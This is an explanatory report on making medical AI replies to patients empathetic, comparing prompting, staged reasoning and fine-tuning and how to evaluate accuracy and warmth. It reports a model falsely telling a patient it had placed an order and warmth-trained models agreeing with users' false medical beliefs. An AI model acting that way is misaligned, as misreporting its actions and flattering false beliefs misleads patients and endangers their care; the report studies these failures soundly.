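
Under these rules, all the empathy has to come from tone and acknowledgment.

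To check the edits, Luo and colleagues split each message into separate medical facts and calculated two fractions:

fact recall = facts in the original that the edit still supports ÷ all facts in the original

fact precision = facts in the edit that the original supports ÷ all facts in the edit

An edit lowers recall when it drops facts and precision when it adds them. By a rough count, the flat reply to the chemotherapy patient contains five facts: that nausea is common, that the team can adjust the medication, when to call about fluids, when to call about fever, and where there may be leaflets. The warmer reply drops the leaflets and the point about nausea being common, so its recall is 3/5, or 0.6. It also adds an instruction to let the team know how bad the nausea has become, so its precision is 3/4, or 0.75. That instruction would break the rule against added advice, even though the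 warmer reply seems to change only the tone.

With the simple prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash kept 91.5% of the physicians' 934 facts, and 9.5% of the facts in its edits were new. Three other models kept 78–80%, and 21–25% of the facts in their edits were new. Terse replies most need a warmer tone, but the models edited them least faithfully, apparently because they add facts to brief replies as if these were incomplete. Mistral's precision was 0.88 on long messages and 0.65 on short ones.

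The rules seem to help. With Gemini, they raised recall from 0.95 to 0.99 and precision from 0.89 to 0.93, though this comparison covers only the 14 general medical questions. Luo and colleagues also report that Gemini had a recall of only 0.39 when it answered the same questions from scratch. But Gemini can't be expected to repeat a physician's answer it never saw, and they accept that some of these replies may have been medically sound.

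The rules may reduce warmth. Two AI judges usually preferred the simple edits to the rule-bound ones, although they disagreed about Gemini's edits. They still rated the rule-bound edits more empathetic than the physicians' originals more than 90% of the time.

Barone and colleagues also tested an editing prompt that included a rule against adding new information. For the consultation service's questions, every model's edits got an average accuracy rating of 3 out of 5, with a standard deviation of 2.83. With two raters, that happens when one gives a 5 and the other a 1, so it is hard to conclude anything about the rule from these ratings.

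### RECAP's five stages

None of these methods makes the model write down what it takes the patient to be feeling. Staged reasoning does. RECAP stands for Reflect, Extract, Calibrate, Align and Produce, and it draws on appraisal theory, the idea in psychology that emotions come from how people evaluate events, such as whether an event threatens their goals and whether they can do anything about it. With the chemotherapy patient, it goes like this:

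1. **Situation summary.** The model condenses the message to 100 words or less. It writes that the patient has a serious illness and is undergoing difficult treatment, and feels overwhelmed and anxious about the future. The sons have disappeared.
2. **Psychological factors.** The model picks three factors that are likely to shape the patient's emotions and gives each a value. Control is low. Support is moderate, because family is present but the patient feels isolated. Uncertainty about the outcome is high.
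3. **Candidate emotions.** The model lists anxiety, fear, overwhelm, sadness, hope, guilt and helplessness.
4. **Ratings.** The model labels each emotion on a five-point scale from "very-unlikely" to "very-likely", and the labels correspond to 0.05, 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 and 0.95. Anxiety, fear and overwhelm get 0.95, guilt and helplessness 0.75, sadness 0.50 and hope 0.25. This list is the emotion profile.
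5. **Reply.** The model receives the profile along with the patient's message, and writes a reply that acknowledges the likeliest feelings before offering guidance. It begins, "I'm really sorry you're feeling so overwhelmed and anxious".

The ratings look more precise than they are. A rating of 0.95 means that the model chose the words "very-likely", not that anyone found 95 out of 100 such patients to be afraid. The ratings also don't have to add up to 1, since a patient can be frightened and guilty at the same time.

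The published prompts don't quite match this description. There are six prompts for the five stages, because naming the factors, giving them values, rating the emotions and writing the reply each have their own prompt. The paper describes five to seven candidate emotions, but the printed prompt asks for three to five. A hospital that copied it would never get the seven-emotion profile in the paper's example, and guilt might be among the missing emotions. Anyone auditing such a system should ask for the prompts in use, because a diagram of the stages won't show these differences.

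A fixed format lets people count what the model writes across many patients. Srinivasan and colleagues did this and found that the models regularly identified control and uncertainty but gave too little weight to relationships, such as support from family. This pattern would be very hard to spot by reading finished replies, but the counts don't show that the profile determines what the model writes to the patient.

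### What the stages gained and cost

For the clinical test, Srinivasan and colleagues used 25 invented cancer scenarios based on anonymised clinical material. Two oncology fellows rated replies from four methods without knowing which method had produced each reply. RECAP averaged 3.41 out of 5, compared with 2.95 for the plain prompt, 2.94 for the persona and 2.93 for an instruction to analyse the patient's emotional cues. It beat these three methods in 76%, 88% and 84% of the scenarios respectively. Its largest gains over the plain prompt were in supportiveness (0.67 points) and recognising emotions (0.59), though it still scored only 3.18 for recognising emotions. These results depend on two raters whose individual scores agreed only weakly.

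RECAP's advantage nearly disappeared in conversation. Over ten simulated conversations of three turns each, RECAP averaged 3.77 and the plain prompt 3.71. RECAP won five, lost four and tied one. The researchers suggest that a longer exchange gives any model more context, and they acknowledge that RECAP treats each turn independently, without tracking how the patient's feelings change. This result is the more relevant one for someone choosing a system for live chat.

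They also ran the methods on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 healthcare conversations with scoring criteria written by physicians. These are the results for the largest model they tested, which has about 120 billion weights:

| Method | Overall | Completeness | Communication | Accuracy | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.57 |
| Emotional-cue instruction | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.15 | 0.56 |
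| Persona | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.14 | 0.55 |
| RECAP | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.14 | 0.54 |

RECAP improved the overall score by 0.08, but the one-sentence persona alone improved it by 0.06, a difference well within the margin of error. Accuracy and instruction following fell, as they did in both smaller models. Accuracy dropped by nearly a fifth, from 0.17 to 0.14, though this change is also small compared with the margin of error. Srinivasan and colleagues argue that the drop reflects a shift in emphasis towards emotional appropriateness, since the underlying model's knowledge has not changed. Even if they are right, that doesn't help a patient who gets a less accurate answer.

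On tests of emotional understanding, RECAP helps larger models less. EQ-Bench3 rates models on a chess-style scale, and RECAP added about 70 points for a model with 8 billion weights, 28 for one with 20 billion and 10 for the largest. On EmoBench, the largest model did just as well with the simple instruction to analyse emotional cues as with RECAP. On SECEU, RECAP brought the smallest model's estimates of emotional intensity closer to people's but moved the largest model's slightly further away. On HealthBench, by contrast, the overall gains grow with model size. All three models are much weaker than the best ones available in late 2026, which may need less help recognising that a cancer patient is frightened.

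RECAP uses roughly three to five times as many tokens as a single prompt, so it costs more and takes longer. The delay hardly matters for a draft that will sit in a clinician's inbox for an hour, but the researchers consider RECAP impractical where patients need a fast reply.

Srinivasan and colleagues excluded fine-tuned models, including SoulChat, to isolate what prompting can do without training. This is a reasonable design, but it means none of these results compares RECAP with the fine-tuned empathy they criticise as opaque.

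### Changing one word

A model's output can be very sensitive to the wording of a prompt. When Luo and colleagues changed "Empathic" in their simple editing prompt to "High Empathic" and then "Extreme Empathic", Gemini's fact precision fell from 0.91 to 0.80 and then 0.78, while recall barely changed. The model kept what the physician had written but added more of its own. Its edits contained on average 1.45 times as many medical facts as the original with the "Empathic" prompt and 2.41 times as many with the "Extreme Empathic" prompt.

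This change would be easy to make by accident. Suppose patients complain that the messages still sound cold, and an administrator adds the word "very" to the prompt. The new instruction has nothing to do with medicine, so it might not occur to anyone to have a clinician recheck the medical content.

### Comfort by rote

Prompted empathy also becomes formulaic, as it did in the fine-tuned models, whose printed replies all opened with "I understand". When o3-mini had no special instructions, its supportive statements usually came in the first or last line. The narrative prompt spread them through the reply, but it also made the model link emotion to symptoms in nearly every reply. Wang and colleagues warn that this can become a "reassurance stamp" if the wording hardly varies. Patients who consult the system every week will learn to skip these statements.

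The same thing happened when models edited text. Barone and colleagues used software to classify the emotions in answers from the consultation service, and found that caring was dominant in 33% of the physicians' versions and 92% of Mixtral's edits. A good clinician is sometimes brisk because the question is simple. Instructions to show empathy in every reply remove that option, so a hospital might do better with a conditional instruction, such as "If the patient expresses distress, acknowledge it once."

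### Fading over a long conversation

In a long conversation, the model gradually stops following its instructions, which researchers call drift. The instructions remain at the top, but they make up a shrinking share of the text, and the model seems to give them less weight.

Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *SEQUOR*, measured how well 11 models kept following instructions over simulated conversations of 50 turns. They gave instructions about style or format in the first turn, such as a limit of 100 words, and checked every reply. With one instruction, the share of replies that followed it fell by 26% on average between the first turn and the last. With three instructions, it fell by 38%. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost no more than 12% with one instruction but 25% with three. A realistic hospital prompt would contain far more than three instructions, but the instructions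 in this study came from the user, and models may keep following a system prompt more reliably.

The effect of style instructions may fade even faster. In *DIAL* (2026), a style instruction given once at the start had almost no effect by the tenth turn. Model size also matters. In *Drift No More?* (2025), a small Llama model broke its word limit by the second turn, while GPT-4.1 kept to it throughout. A single reminder was enough to bring the small model back within the limit.

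Reminders don't always work so well. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, had four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, play a student with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns. Judge models scored how strongly the symptoms showed, on a scale from 0 to 54. Without any reminder, the average fell from 27.5 to 7.6, so by the end the student showed few symptoms. Short reminders slowed the decline by 22–27%, and repeating the whole persona slowed it by 35–38%. The best method, in which another model identified what had faded and wrote a specific correction, slowed the decline by 87%, but no method stopped it completely.

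Playing a distracted student is very different from comforting a patient, and warmth may well last longer because models already tend to be agreeable. Leins and colleagues suggest that this tendency may pull models away from personas that go against social expectations. If they are right, the instructions a model is most likely to stop following in a hospital are the ones that restrain it. After 30 turns with a frightened patient, for example, it might still follow "be kind" but no longer follow "never predict recovery".

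Models may be especially prone to drift in emotional conversations. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked models' internal states and found that they moved furthest from the usual assistant persona in therapy-like and philosophical conversations, and hardly moved in coding conversations. Those models had no system prompt to keep them in that persona. *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence, found that 11 models got worse during conversations of 5 to 11 turns. Models did not score lower overall in longer conversations, but only 38 of the 200 conversations went beyond six turns.

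Drift matters little for inbox drafts, where the model usually answers one message at a time. In live chat, the deployer can have the software repeat the key instructions every few turns, and should test the system at turn 30 as well as turn 1. RECAP should drift less because it resends its instructions with every message. But it has no memory, so it may comfort the patient about the same fear repeatedly.

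### Mistakes that reach the reply

Splitting the work into stages creates another way to fail. Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge that an early mistake can skew every later stage and produce a confident but distorted emotion profile. Their own example comes close to this. The summary leaves out the patient's sons, and in the printed prompts, the step that chooses the three factors receives only the summary. The later steps also receive the patient's original message, so they could recover what was lost, and the family does reappear as a source of support. But the profile never mentions the patient's actual problem, which is what to say to their sons.

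Patients who hide their distress are harder to respond to well. If the patient had written, "I'm fine really, just a bit fed up with being sick," the model might rate fear as unlikely and reply cheerfully, even with every stage working as designed. Srinivasan and colleagues warn that RECAP can underestimate risk in such cases and respond too gently. They also advise against using it for triage, urgent symptoms or risk of self-harm, where attention to feelings can dilute the urgency. If the chemotherapy patient mentions a temperature of 38.5°C, the system should skip the emotion profile and tell them to call the hospital now.

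## Choosing a method: effects on quality and accuracy

RECAP's replies were warmer and slightly less accurate than plain ones, but the drop in accuracy was small enough to be chance. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) found a much clearer effect in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They trained five models to sound warmer, and all five made more mistakes. They also tried to get the same warmth from a system prompt, so their experiment is directly relevant to choosing between fine-tuning and prompting.

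### The Oxford warmth experiment

The researchers, at the Oxford Internet Institute, started with conversations donated by ChatGPT users. They sampled 1,617 conversations, containing 3,667 replies, equally from six kinds, including factual questions, requests for advice and requests that the model had refused. They instructed GPT-4o to make every reply warmer while keeping its exact meaning and factual accuracy, then compared 50 of the rewrites with the originals to check that it had followed the instructions.

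They then fine-tuned five models from 2024 on the warmer replies. They used LoRA adapters for four open models with between 8 and 70 billion weights, and OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-4o. Warmth rose sharply over the first two passes through the data and then levelled off, so they compared each original model with its version after two passes.

All the models answered 500 questions from each of three tests and 125 from a fourth. The medical questions came from exams, but the researchers reworded them to sound as if a worried relative were asking. For example, "A 15-year-old boy presents with" became "My brother, a 15-year-old".

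| Test | Subject | Rise in error rate after warmth training |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medicine | 8.6 points |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 8.4 points |
| Disinfo | Conspiracy theories | 5.4 points |
| TriviaQA | General knowledge | 4.9 points |

Warmth training raised the error rate by an average of 7.43 percentage points, after allowing for differences between models and tests. This was a large increase, given that the original models had been wrong on 4% to 35% of the questions. On medical questions, the increase was about one extra wrong answer for every 12 questions. The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* and the paper's abstract both give a rise of 10 to 30 points, but most of the averages in the paper's results are below that range.

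### Sad patients with false beliefs

Because patients rarely ask a question without context, the researchers repeated the tests with an added sentence about the user's feelings, the user's relationship with the model, or how much was at stake. When the user expressed sadness, the gap between the warm and original models grew from 7.43 points to 11.9. Anger and happiness made no clear difference. The gap narrowed to 5.24 points when the user expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it.

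The researchers also added false beliefs to the questions, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." Every model did worse on these questions, but the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals', and 12.1 points higher when the message was also emotional. Agreeing with a user's false belief is called sycophancy.

A chemotherapy patient could easily write, "I feel so low today. My temperature is 38.5°C, but I think that's just the chemo." This message contains both sadness and a dangerous false belief, and the patient could die if a kind reply agrees with that belief.

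Standard tests would not have revealed the problem. The warm models did about as well as the originals on a broad multiple-choice exam and on school mathematics, and they refused harmful requests about as often. The exception was the smallest model, which lost 8.6 points on the exam. A vendor could therefore truthfully show a hospital nearly unchanged benchmark scores for a model that had become worse at answering frightened people.

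### What the cold models rule out

Fine-tuning on any data can damage a model, so the warmth might not have caused the higher error rates. To check, the researchers fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The error rates of these cold models ranged from 3 percentage points above the originals' to 13 below. They were consistently lower than the warm models' error rates, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of the comparisons.

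This rules out the explanation that any fine-tuning on these conversations would have done the same harm. Reply length also accounts for little of the harm. The warm replies were shorter, at 734 characters against 877, but adjusting for length only reduced the average effect from 7.43 points to 6.99.

The control is imperfect because, as Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge, the warm and cold replies may differ in more than warmth, and a concise, direct style might itself improve accuracy. They also had to use a lower learning rate for the cold version of GPT-4o. Still, a hospital can conclude that fine-tuning isn't dangerous in itself, and that it should closely examine the target replies to patients who are wrong.

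### The same warmth from a prompt

For three of the models, the researchers put the warmth instructions into a system prompt instead of changing the weights. Accuracy fell here too, but usually by less, and not on every model or test. The drops were larger on messages containing a false belief, at up to 14 points for Qwen-32b and 12 for Llama-70b.

Prompting looks safer than fine-tuning on average, but it can still do harm. The prompts may also have done less harm because they produced less warmth. If so, a hospital that kept strengthening its prompt until patients were satisfied could end up with the same losses. The fairest comparison would be between replies that readers find equally warm.

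*Psychological Steering in LLMs* (Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues, 2025) found prompting more effective than fine-tuning for changing a model's tone. The researchers tried to make Llama 3.1 8B express particular emotions, such as joy or anger, in open-ended writing. A strongly worded instruction worked 78% of the time, and adding examples raised this to 87%. Fine-tuning worked 74% of the time with SFT and 58% with DPO. But prompts gave poor control over how intense the emotion was. The researchers also found that steering a model towards joy could make it worse at resisting false claims in a question, which fits the Oxford result.

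### Would this happen in a hospital?

Ibrahim and colleagues say they don't know how large these losses are in deployed systems. Their experiment might underestimate the losses, because its training conversations were fairly ordinary and developers of companionship or counselling products may train on much more intimate ones. It might also overestimate them, because commercial developers can use more sophisticated training and because messages that combine personal disclosure, emotion and a factual question may be rare in practice.

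They may be rare for a general chatbot, but they are a large part of what an oncology service receives. A better reason for doubt is that all five models are old and far weaker than the best models of late 2026, which may be better at being kind and correct at once. A hospital can test its own system by running the same medical questions with and without the empathy instructions, and with and without a false belief, although a few dozen questions would be too few to detect a loss of this size.

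The researchers suggest training on replies in which someone disagrees honestly but warmly, as skilled therapists do. They didn't test this, but it would be worth asking a vendor whether its training data includes such replies.

### Fine-tuning on a hospital's own messages

The Oxford data were unrelated to hospitals, but an early comparison from Vanderbilt University Medical Center used real patient messages. In *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages*, Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned LLaMA-65B on about 499,000 pairs of messages and replies to create CLAIR-Short. They created CLAIR-Long by adding 5,000 online consultations in which ChatGPT had rewritten the doctors' answers to be more informative and empathetic.

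Four primary care physicians rated replies to ten messages without knowing their source. They rated CLAIR-Short about the same as the real clinicians, with both neutral on empathy. They rated CLAIR-Long and ChatGPT higher, with no significant difference between the two on empathy, accuracy or usefulness, though ChatGPT answered the patient's question more directly. Training on half a million real replies had made the model write like a busy clinician. The 5,000 rewritten replies made it warm but also wordy, and a typical CLAIR-Long reply was about 1,600 characters long, compared with 200 for CLAIR-Short. One physician thought that a CLAIR-Long reply contained "perhaps too much empathy".

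A test of models from 2023 on ten messages can't settle a choice made today, but two of the mistakes are still instructive. In one reply, the model chose an older antibiotic for travellers' diarrhoea, which the team traced partly to local clinicians who had departed from guidelines. In another, which ranked third out of 70, the model told a patient with a suspected bladder infection, "I have placed an order for this," although it had ordered nothing. Liu and colleagues nevertheless reported finding no hallucinations.

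Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, made a more thorough comparison at Dartmouth. They adapted three small models, each with about 8 billion weights, in several ways. One prompt described eight things that good replies often contain, such as empathy, questions about symptoms, and advice on what to do if things get worse. They also used SFT on 144,000 real exchanges and, separately, DPO on pairs of better and worse replies built around the same eight themes. Software then estimated how often each kind of content appeared.

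| Source of replies | Empathy | Questions about symptoms | Medical assessment | What to do if things get worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 85% | 36% | 34% | 22% |
| Models with minimal instructions | 94% | 2% | 89% | 18% |
| Prompt with eight themes | 95% | 26% | 94% | 18% |
| SFT | 97% | 2% | 23% | 2% |
| DPO with themes | 99% | 29% | 28% | 25% |

The methods hardly differ in empathy, because nearly every draft had some. The last column matters more, since only 2% of drafts after SFT told the patient what to do if things got worse, with advice such as "call immediately if your temperature reaches 38°C". The prompted models kept such advice but offered a medical assessment in almost every reply, nearly three times as often as clinicians did.

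The researchers also estimated how much editing each draft would need. On real messages, 15% of the content in the SFT drafts matched what an expert clinician had written, against 6% for the themed prompt. But the SFT drafts covered only 16% of the expert's reply, against 30% for the prompt. Clinicians would therefore have less to delete from the fine-tuned drafts but more to add. That is probably worse for safety, because they can see what to delete but have to remember what is missing.

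The DPO results are this study's best argument for fine-tuning. On a public set of partly invented messages, the best small model got 0.25 on a score combining the two measures, and Gemini 2.5 Pro with the themed prompt got 0.26. One clinician's reply, used as a draft for another, scored 0.24, so neither system had much room to improve without learning an individual clinician's preferences. The score measures resemblance to one expert's reply, not accuracy, but it suggests that a model small enough to run inside the hospital can do nearly as well as a far larger rented one.

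### Mixed results in counselling

*PromptSense* (Lee, Zhou and Sun, 2026) favours prompting. It compared prompting a model with 8 billion weights, fine-tuning it on 2,612 counselling exchanges, and training it further with scores from another model. AI judges gave the original model 8.73 out of 10, the fine-tuned model 8.68 and the further-trained model 8.74. With two different prompts, the original model scored 8.83 and 8.85.

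These differences are tiny, and no person rated the replies. The prompts were supposed to help by including separate software's estimate of what the user was feeling. That software put only 68% of test posts in the right mental-health category, so it must often have given the model wrong information. Some of the improvement may come from the prompt's opening line, which tells the model to be a compassionate psychologist.

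In *The Thinking Therapist* (Tahir, 2025), the effect of fine-tuning on empathy depended on the training method. Tahir trained a model with 3 billion weights on 50 invented sessions of acceptance and commitment therapy, which teaches people to relate differently to painful thoughts. Each version of the model talked to 150 simulated patients, and an AI judge rated its empathy. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) lowered the average rating from 5.45 to 4.72, while training on preferences between replies raised it to 5.76. Having the model reason before replying recovered some of the loss from SFT but didn't help the preference-trained version.

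Tsai and Chen's results also favoured preference training over SFT. Tahir's explanation is that a model learns the content of therapy sessions from imitation and the process from preferences, which is plausible but still a guess. Preference training is difficult in practice because someone has to pair each good reply with a worse one and decide what makes it worse. If they choose on warmth alone, they could easily recreate the Oxford problem.

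The result most favourable to fine-tuning is in *Distilling Empathy from Large Language Models* (2025), where small fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models beat GPT-4o at empathetic replies, as judged by Gemini. But GPT-4o had only a basic prompt in this comparison, and it had also improved the empathy of the replies that the small models learned from. The experiment shows that fine-tuning can give a much smaller model the effect of careful prompting, so the choice between the two methods is less stark than it sounds. Prompted models also wrote the warm replies in the Oxford experiment (GPT-4o) and in CLAIR-Long (ChatGPT).

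### Looking up the patient's record

A hospital may gain more from giving the model better information than from fine-tuning or prompting it to set its tone. *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026) compared Epic's built-in drafts with drafts from two systems that the Mayo Clinic manages. In the Mayo systems, one model searches the patient's records and another, either GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, writes the reply. Mayo prompted these models and did not fine-tune them.

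Six clinicians rated drafts for 51 messages without knowing their source. Overall quality averaged 2.95 out of 5 for Epic's drafts, 4.27 for GPT-4.1's and 4.39 for Gemini's. The clinicians thought that about 70% of the Mayo drafts needed no editing, compared with 28% of Epic's. Completeness and empathy improved most.

The two kinds of system differed in their models, prompts and access to records, so we can't tell how much each difference contributed. Epic's drafts also used some information from the record. Still, it makes sense that knowing the patient's treatment would improve empathy as well as completeness. "I'm sorry the nausea came back after your second cycle" is kinder than "I'm sorry you're feeling unwell", and training on other people's messages can't supply that detail. The researchers didn't measure editing time, and a draft that looks finished still needs checking.

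### Local voice, privacy and cost

Vanderbilt's physicians found CLAIR-Short's replies more typical of a primary care doctor and ChatGPT's replies robotic. If clinicians reject drafts because they don't sound like the clinic, fine-tuning on the clinic's own messages could help. Including a few example replies in the prompt might work as well, and would be cheaper to try first. The Dartmouth team also found that clinicians differ greatly from one another, so a hospital-wide voice may not match any particular doctor's.

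Privacy is a reason to control where a model runs, though people often give it as a reason to fine-tune. A hospital can run an open model on its own machines and only prompt it. Seegmiller and colleagues kept real patient messages on a secure server and sent commercial models only de-identified, partly invented ones. Mayo instead connected commercial models to real records in an environment it manages. Privacy concerns do lead some hospitals towards small models, which have more to gain from fine-tuning. But fine-tuning adds a privacy risk, because the model can memorise messages it was trained on.

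Vanderbilt's training took four high-end graphics processors and five days. A fine-tuned model can then be cheaper to run, because it needs fewer instructions and tends to give shorter answers. In one interviewing task in *YIELD* (2026), prompted models averaged 540 tokens and fine-tuned models averaged 180. At that rate, a hospital answering 1,000 messages a day would save about 131 million tokens a year. This would save about $1,300 at an assumed $10 per million tokens, which would pay for very little of the clinicians' time needed to check the training data.

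Speed is a better argument than money, at least in live chat, where staged reasoning such as RECAP's may be too slow.

### Whether the provider allows fine-tuning

A hospital that uses OpenAI's models may no longer be able to choose fine-tuning. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company closed fine-tuning in May 2026 to organisations that had never fine-tuned a model with it, and in July to those that hadn't recently used a fine-tuned model. The remaining customers can't begin new training after 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will keep working only until OpenAI retires their base models.

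Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) reports that OpenAI will remove GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their smaller versions from its developer interface on 14 January 2027, and that their fine-tuned versions will stop working the same day. OpenAI gave three months' notice, although its policy promises at least six for models in general release. A hospital that had spent a year building a warm, clinically tested version of GPT-4o would have three months to replace it, with no newer OpenAI model available to fine-tune.

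After OpenAI's announcement, the software vendor Tessl reported that businesses could still fine-tune Gemini through Google's Vertex AI and Claude through Amazon Bedrock. Open models are the safest choice for a hospital worried about losing access to its model, because it can keep the weights and nobody else can switch them off. The hospital would still have to retrain the model as medical guidelines change.

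Prompted systems are also affected when a provider retires a model. Mayo's GPT-4.1 system will need a new model if it depends on OpenAI's interface, but the team can keep its prompts and record search, and its clinicians had already rated the Gemini version about as highly. The team would still have to retest the system, which can take considerable work. OpenAI's named replacement, GPT-6 Luna, reasons before it answers by default, which Digital Matters warns can slow replies.

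### A starting point for each setting

None of these experiments compared the two methods in live use with patients, so the recommendations below are judgements. They favour starting with prompting, mainly because a hospital can try it quickly and withdraw it as quickly if accuracy falls.

| Setting | Start with | Good reasons to fine-tune | Test especially |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft replies in a clinician's inbox | A prompted model that can search the patient's record | The hospital needs a small model on its own machines, or clinicians reject the drafts' style even with examples in the prompt | Whether drafts still say when to call for help, and whether they claim actions that nobody took |
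| Medical chat directly with patients | A prompted model with modest empathy instructions, and separate fixed rules for emergencies | Replies must be faster than a long prompt allows, and the training data includes kind but firm corrections | Sad or frightened patients who state a false medical belief |
| Mental health chatbot | A prompted model, as a baseline that any trained model has to beat | Clinicians can write or vet the dialogues and also supply worse replies for preference training | Whole conversations, including ones where the kind reply is to disagree |

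## Testing whether replies are empathetic and accurate

After a hospital picks a method, it still has to test whether its system's replies are empathetic and whether they are correct. It should test these separately, because a patient may like a reply that is wrong. It also has to choose the judges, who can be patients, clinicians, other language models, or classifiers (small programs trained to score one thing, such as warmth).

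### AI replies compared with doctors' replies

In the best-known comparison, from 2023, Ayers and colleagues took 195 questions that physicians had answered on a public online forum and had ChatGPT answer them too. Clinicians who didn't know the source judged 45.1% of the chatbot's answers empathetic, against 4.6% of the physicians'. The chatbot's answers averaged 211 words and the physicians' 52. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5, so the study is now mostly of historical interest, but later researchers copied its design many times.

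*Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (Richter, Buszello and colleagues, 2026) reviewed ten such studies and pooled the empathy ratings from four. The AI replies scored 1.02 standard deviations higher (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 1.60). This is a large effect, but the results of the four studies differed far more than chance would explain. One of them, on inflammatory bowel disease, found practically no difference (3.98 out of 5 for ChatGPT and 3.95 for the specialists). Another, with 1,133 multiple sclerosis patients, favoured ChatGPT by 1.38 points on a 10-to-50 scale, a difference that is statistically clear but too small for most patients to notice. None of the ten studies was a randomised trial, and most had people rate single written answers outside real care.

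In *Patients Prefer Human Empathy, but Not Always Human Wording*, Samardzic, Curkovic and colleagues (2025) gave 129 patients at an emergency eye clinic in Split, Croatia, two discharge texts about their own visit, one by the doctor who had treated them and one by GPT-5, without saying which was which. The patients rated the doctor's text higher for empathy (4.30 out of 5, compared with 3.97 for GPT-5's) but rated the two about equally for clarity, trust and usefulness. When asked which they preferred overall, 47 chose the doctor's, 43 chose GPT-5's and 39 had no preference.

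### Why the results differ

Length and haste probably explain much of the chatbot's advantage. In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025) had trained coders rate how hurried the replies to 65 of the forum questions seemed, on a scale from 1 to 3. The coders didn't know who had written each reply. The physicians' replies averaged 2.42 and the chatbot's 1.11. *Empathy AI in healthcare* identifies length as a predictor of compassion ratings. In Split, both texts had the same headings and the same target of 130 to 150 words, so length couldn't give GPT-5 an advantage.

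The doctors in Split had also met the patient. GPT-5 received only a summary of the diagnosis, treatment, follow-up and warning signs, yet one of the three empathy questions was whether the text addressed the patient's concerns. The prompt called for a warm tone but also required fixed sections and banned any closing remark, which left little room for warmth. It might be fairer to conclude that a model can't respond to concerns missing from its input than that doctors are more empathetic.

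Ratings also depend on who readers think wrote the reply. Ruben and colleagues had 1,454 members of the public each rate one forum reply, labeled as written by either a physician or a chatbot. With the physician label, the chatbot's replies scored 3.65 for empathy and physicians' replies scored 2.58. With the chatbot label, the scores were 3.30 and 2.33. So a blinded test will overstate how warm a reply seems to patients if the hospital tells them, as it should, that software wrote it.

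Another weakness of nearly all these studies is that nobody reads the same system's replies for months. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues compared 3,265 replies from six models with 1,290 written by people. They found that the models kept using one well-liked sequence of moves that included validating the feeling and paraphrasing it. Ratings from people who see this template only once can't show whether they would tire of it.

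*AI vs. Physician-Generated Empathic Statements in Cancer* (2026), a news item from the Center to Advance Palliative Care (CAPC), describes a study in which people living with cancer preferred AI-generated empathic statements even to those of palliative care physicians, who specialise in hard conversations. Positive language may have been the reason. That should concern hospitals a little, because a positive statement such as "You'll be feeling better soon" can be untrue.

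For these reasons, a published average is a poor guide to how a particular hospital's system will perform. It is more useful to compare the system's replies with those the hospital's own clinicians send now, keeping the replies similar in length and giving the system and the clinicians the same access to the patient's record.

### What patients can and can't judge

Only patients can report whether they felt understood, and experts are bad at guessing it. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) had three communication experts, a pool of crowdworkers and three language models rate 200 conversations. Some support-seekers had rated the replies themselves, and the experts' ratings hardly matched theirs. The crowdworkers' ratings came closer, though perhaps only because they and the support-seekers both rate generously.

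Clinicians have to judge whether replies are accurate, because patients can't be expected to check the medical content. In one study that Richter and colleagues reviewed, physicians flagged a few of ChatGPT's answers as potentially harmful, but patients rated those answers highly too. A satisfaction survey would therefore miss the kind of error that matters most.

Hospitals often ask the clinicians who check replies for accuracy to judge empathy too, perhaps because they are already involved. This works less well than hospitals might hope.

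### What kappa means

Suppose two nurses check 100 replies for whether each one acknowledges the patient's fear. Each says yes to 80 of them, and they agree on 84. That sounds excellent, but two people who said yes to 80% of replies at random would still agree on 68 (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) ÷ 0.32 = 0.5. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. Kumar and colleagues use the conventional labels of fair for 0.2 to 0.4, moderate for 0.4 to 0.6, and substantial for anything higher.

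For scores from 1 to 5, researchers use weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. In the quadratic version, a gap of four points counts sixteen times as much as a gap of one.

The two oncology fellows who judged RECAP, the staged prompting method, had a weighted kappa of 0.09, meaning their disagreements were only 9% smaller, by this measure, than if one fellow's scores had been shuffled. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute this to one fellow being stricter (their average ratings were 3.50 and 2.61), and say the two did not disagree about which replies were better. But the fellows' rank correlation, which is unaffected by strictness, was only 0.20, so they also disagreed about which replies were better. The paper also reports that 78.2% of their ratings were within one point of each other, but two people picking at random among 2, 3 and 4 would be that close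 78% of the time.

RECAP's higher average still has some value, because random noise in individual ratings mostly cancels out over 25 scenarios and hides real differences more often than it creates false ones. But a different pair of oncologists might have ranked the methods differently, and one fellow's score for one reply is very weak evidence of its quality. An auditor investigating a complaint should therefore not ask a single doctor to rate the message out of five.

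### Why trained clinicians disagree

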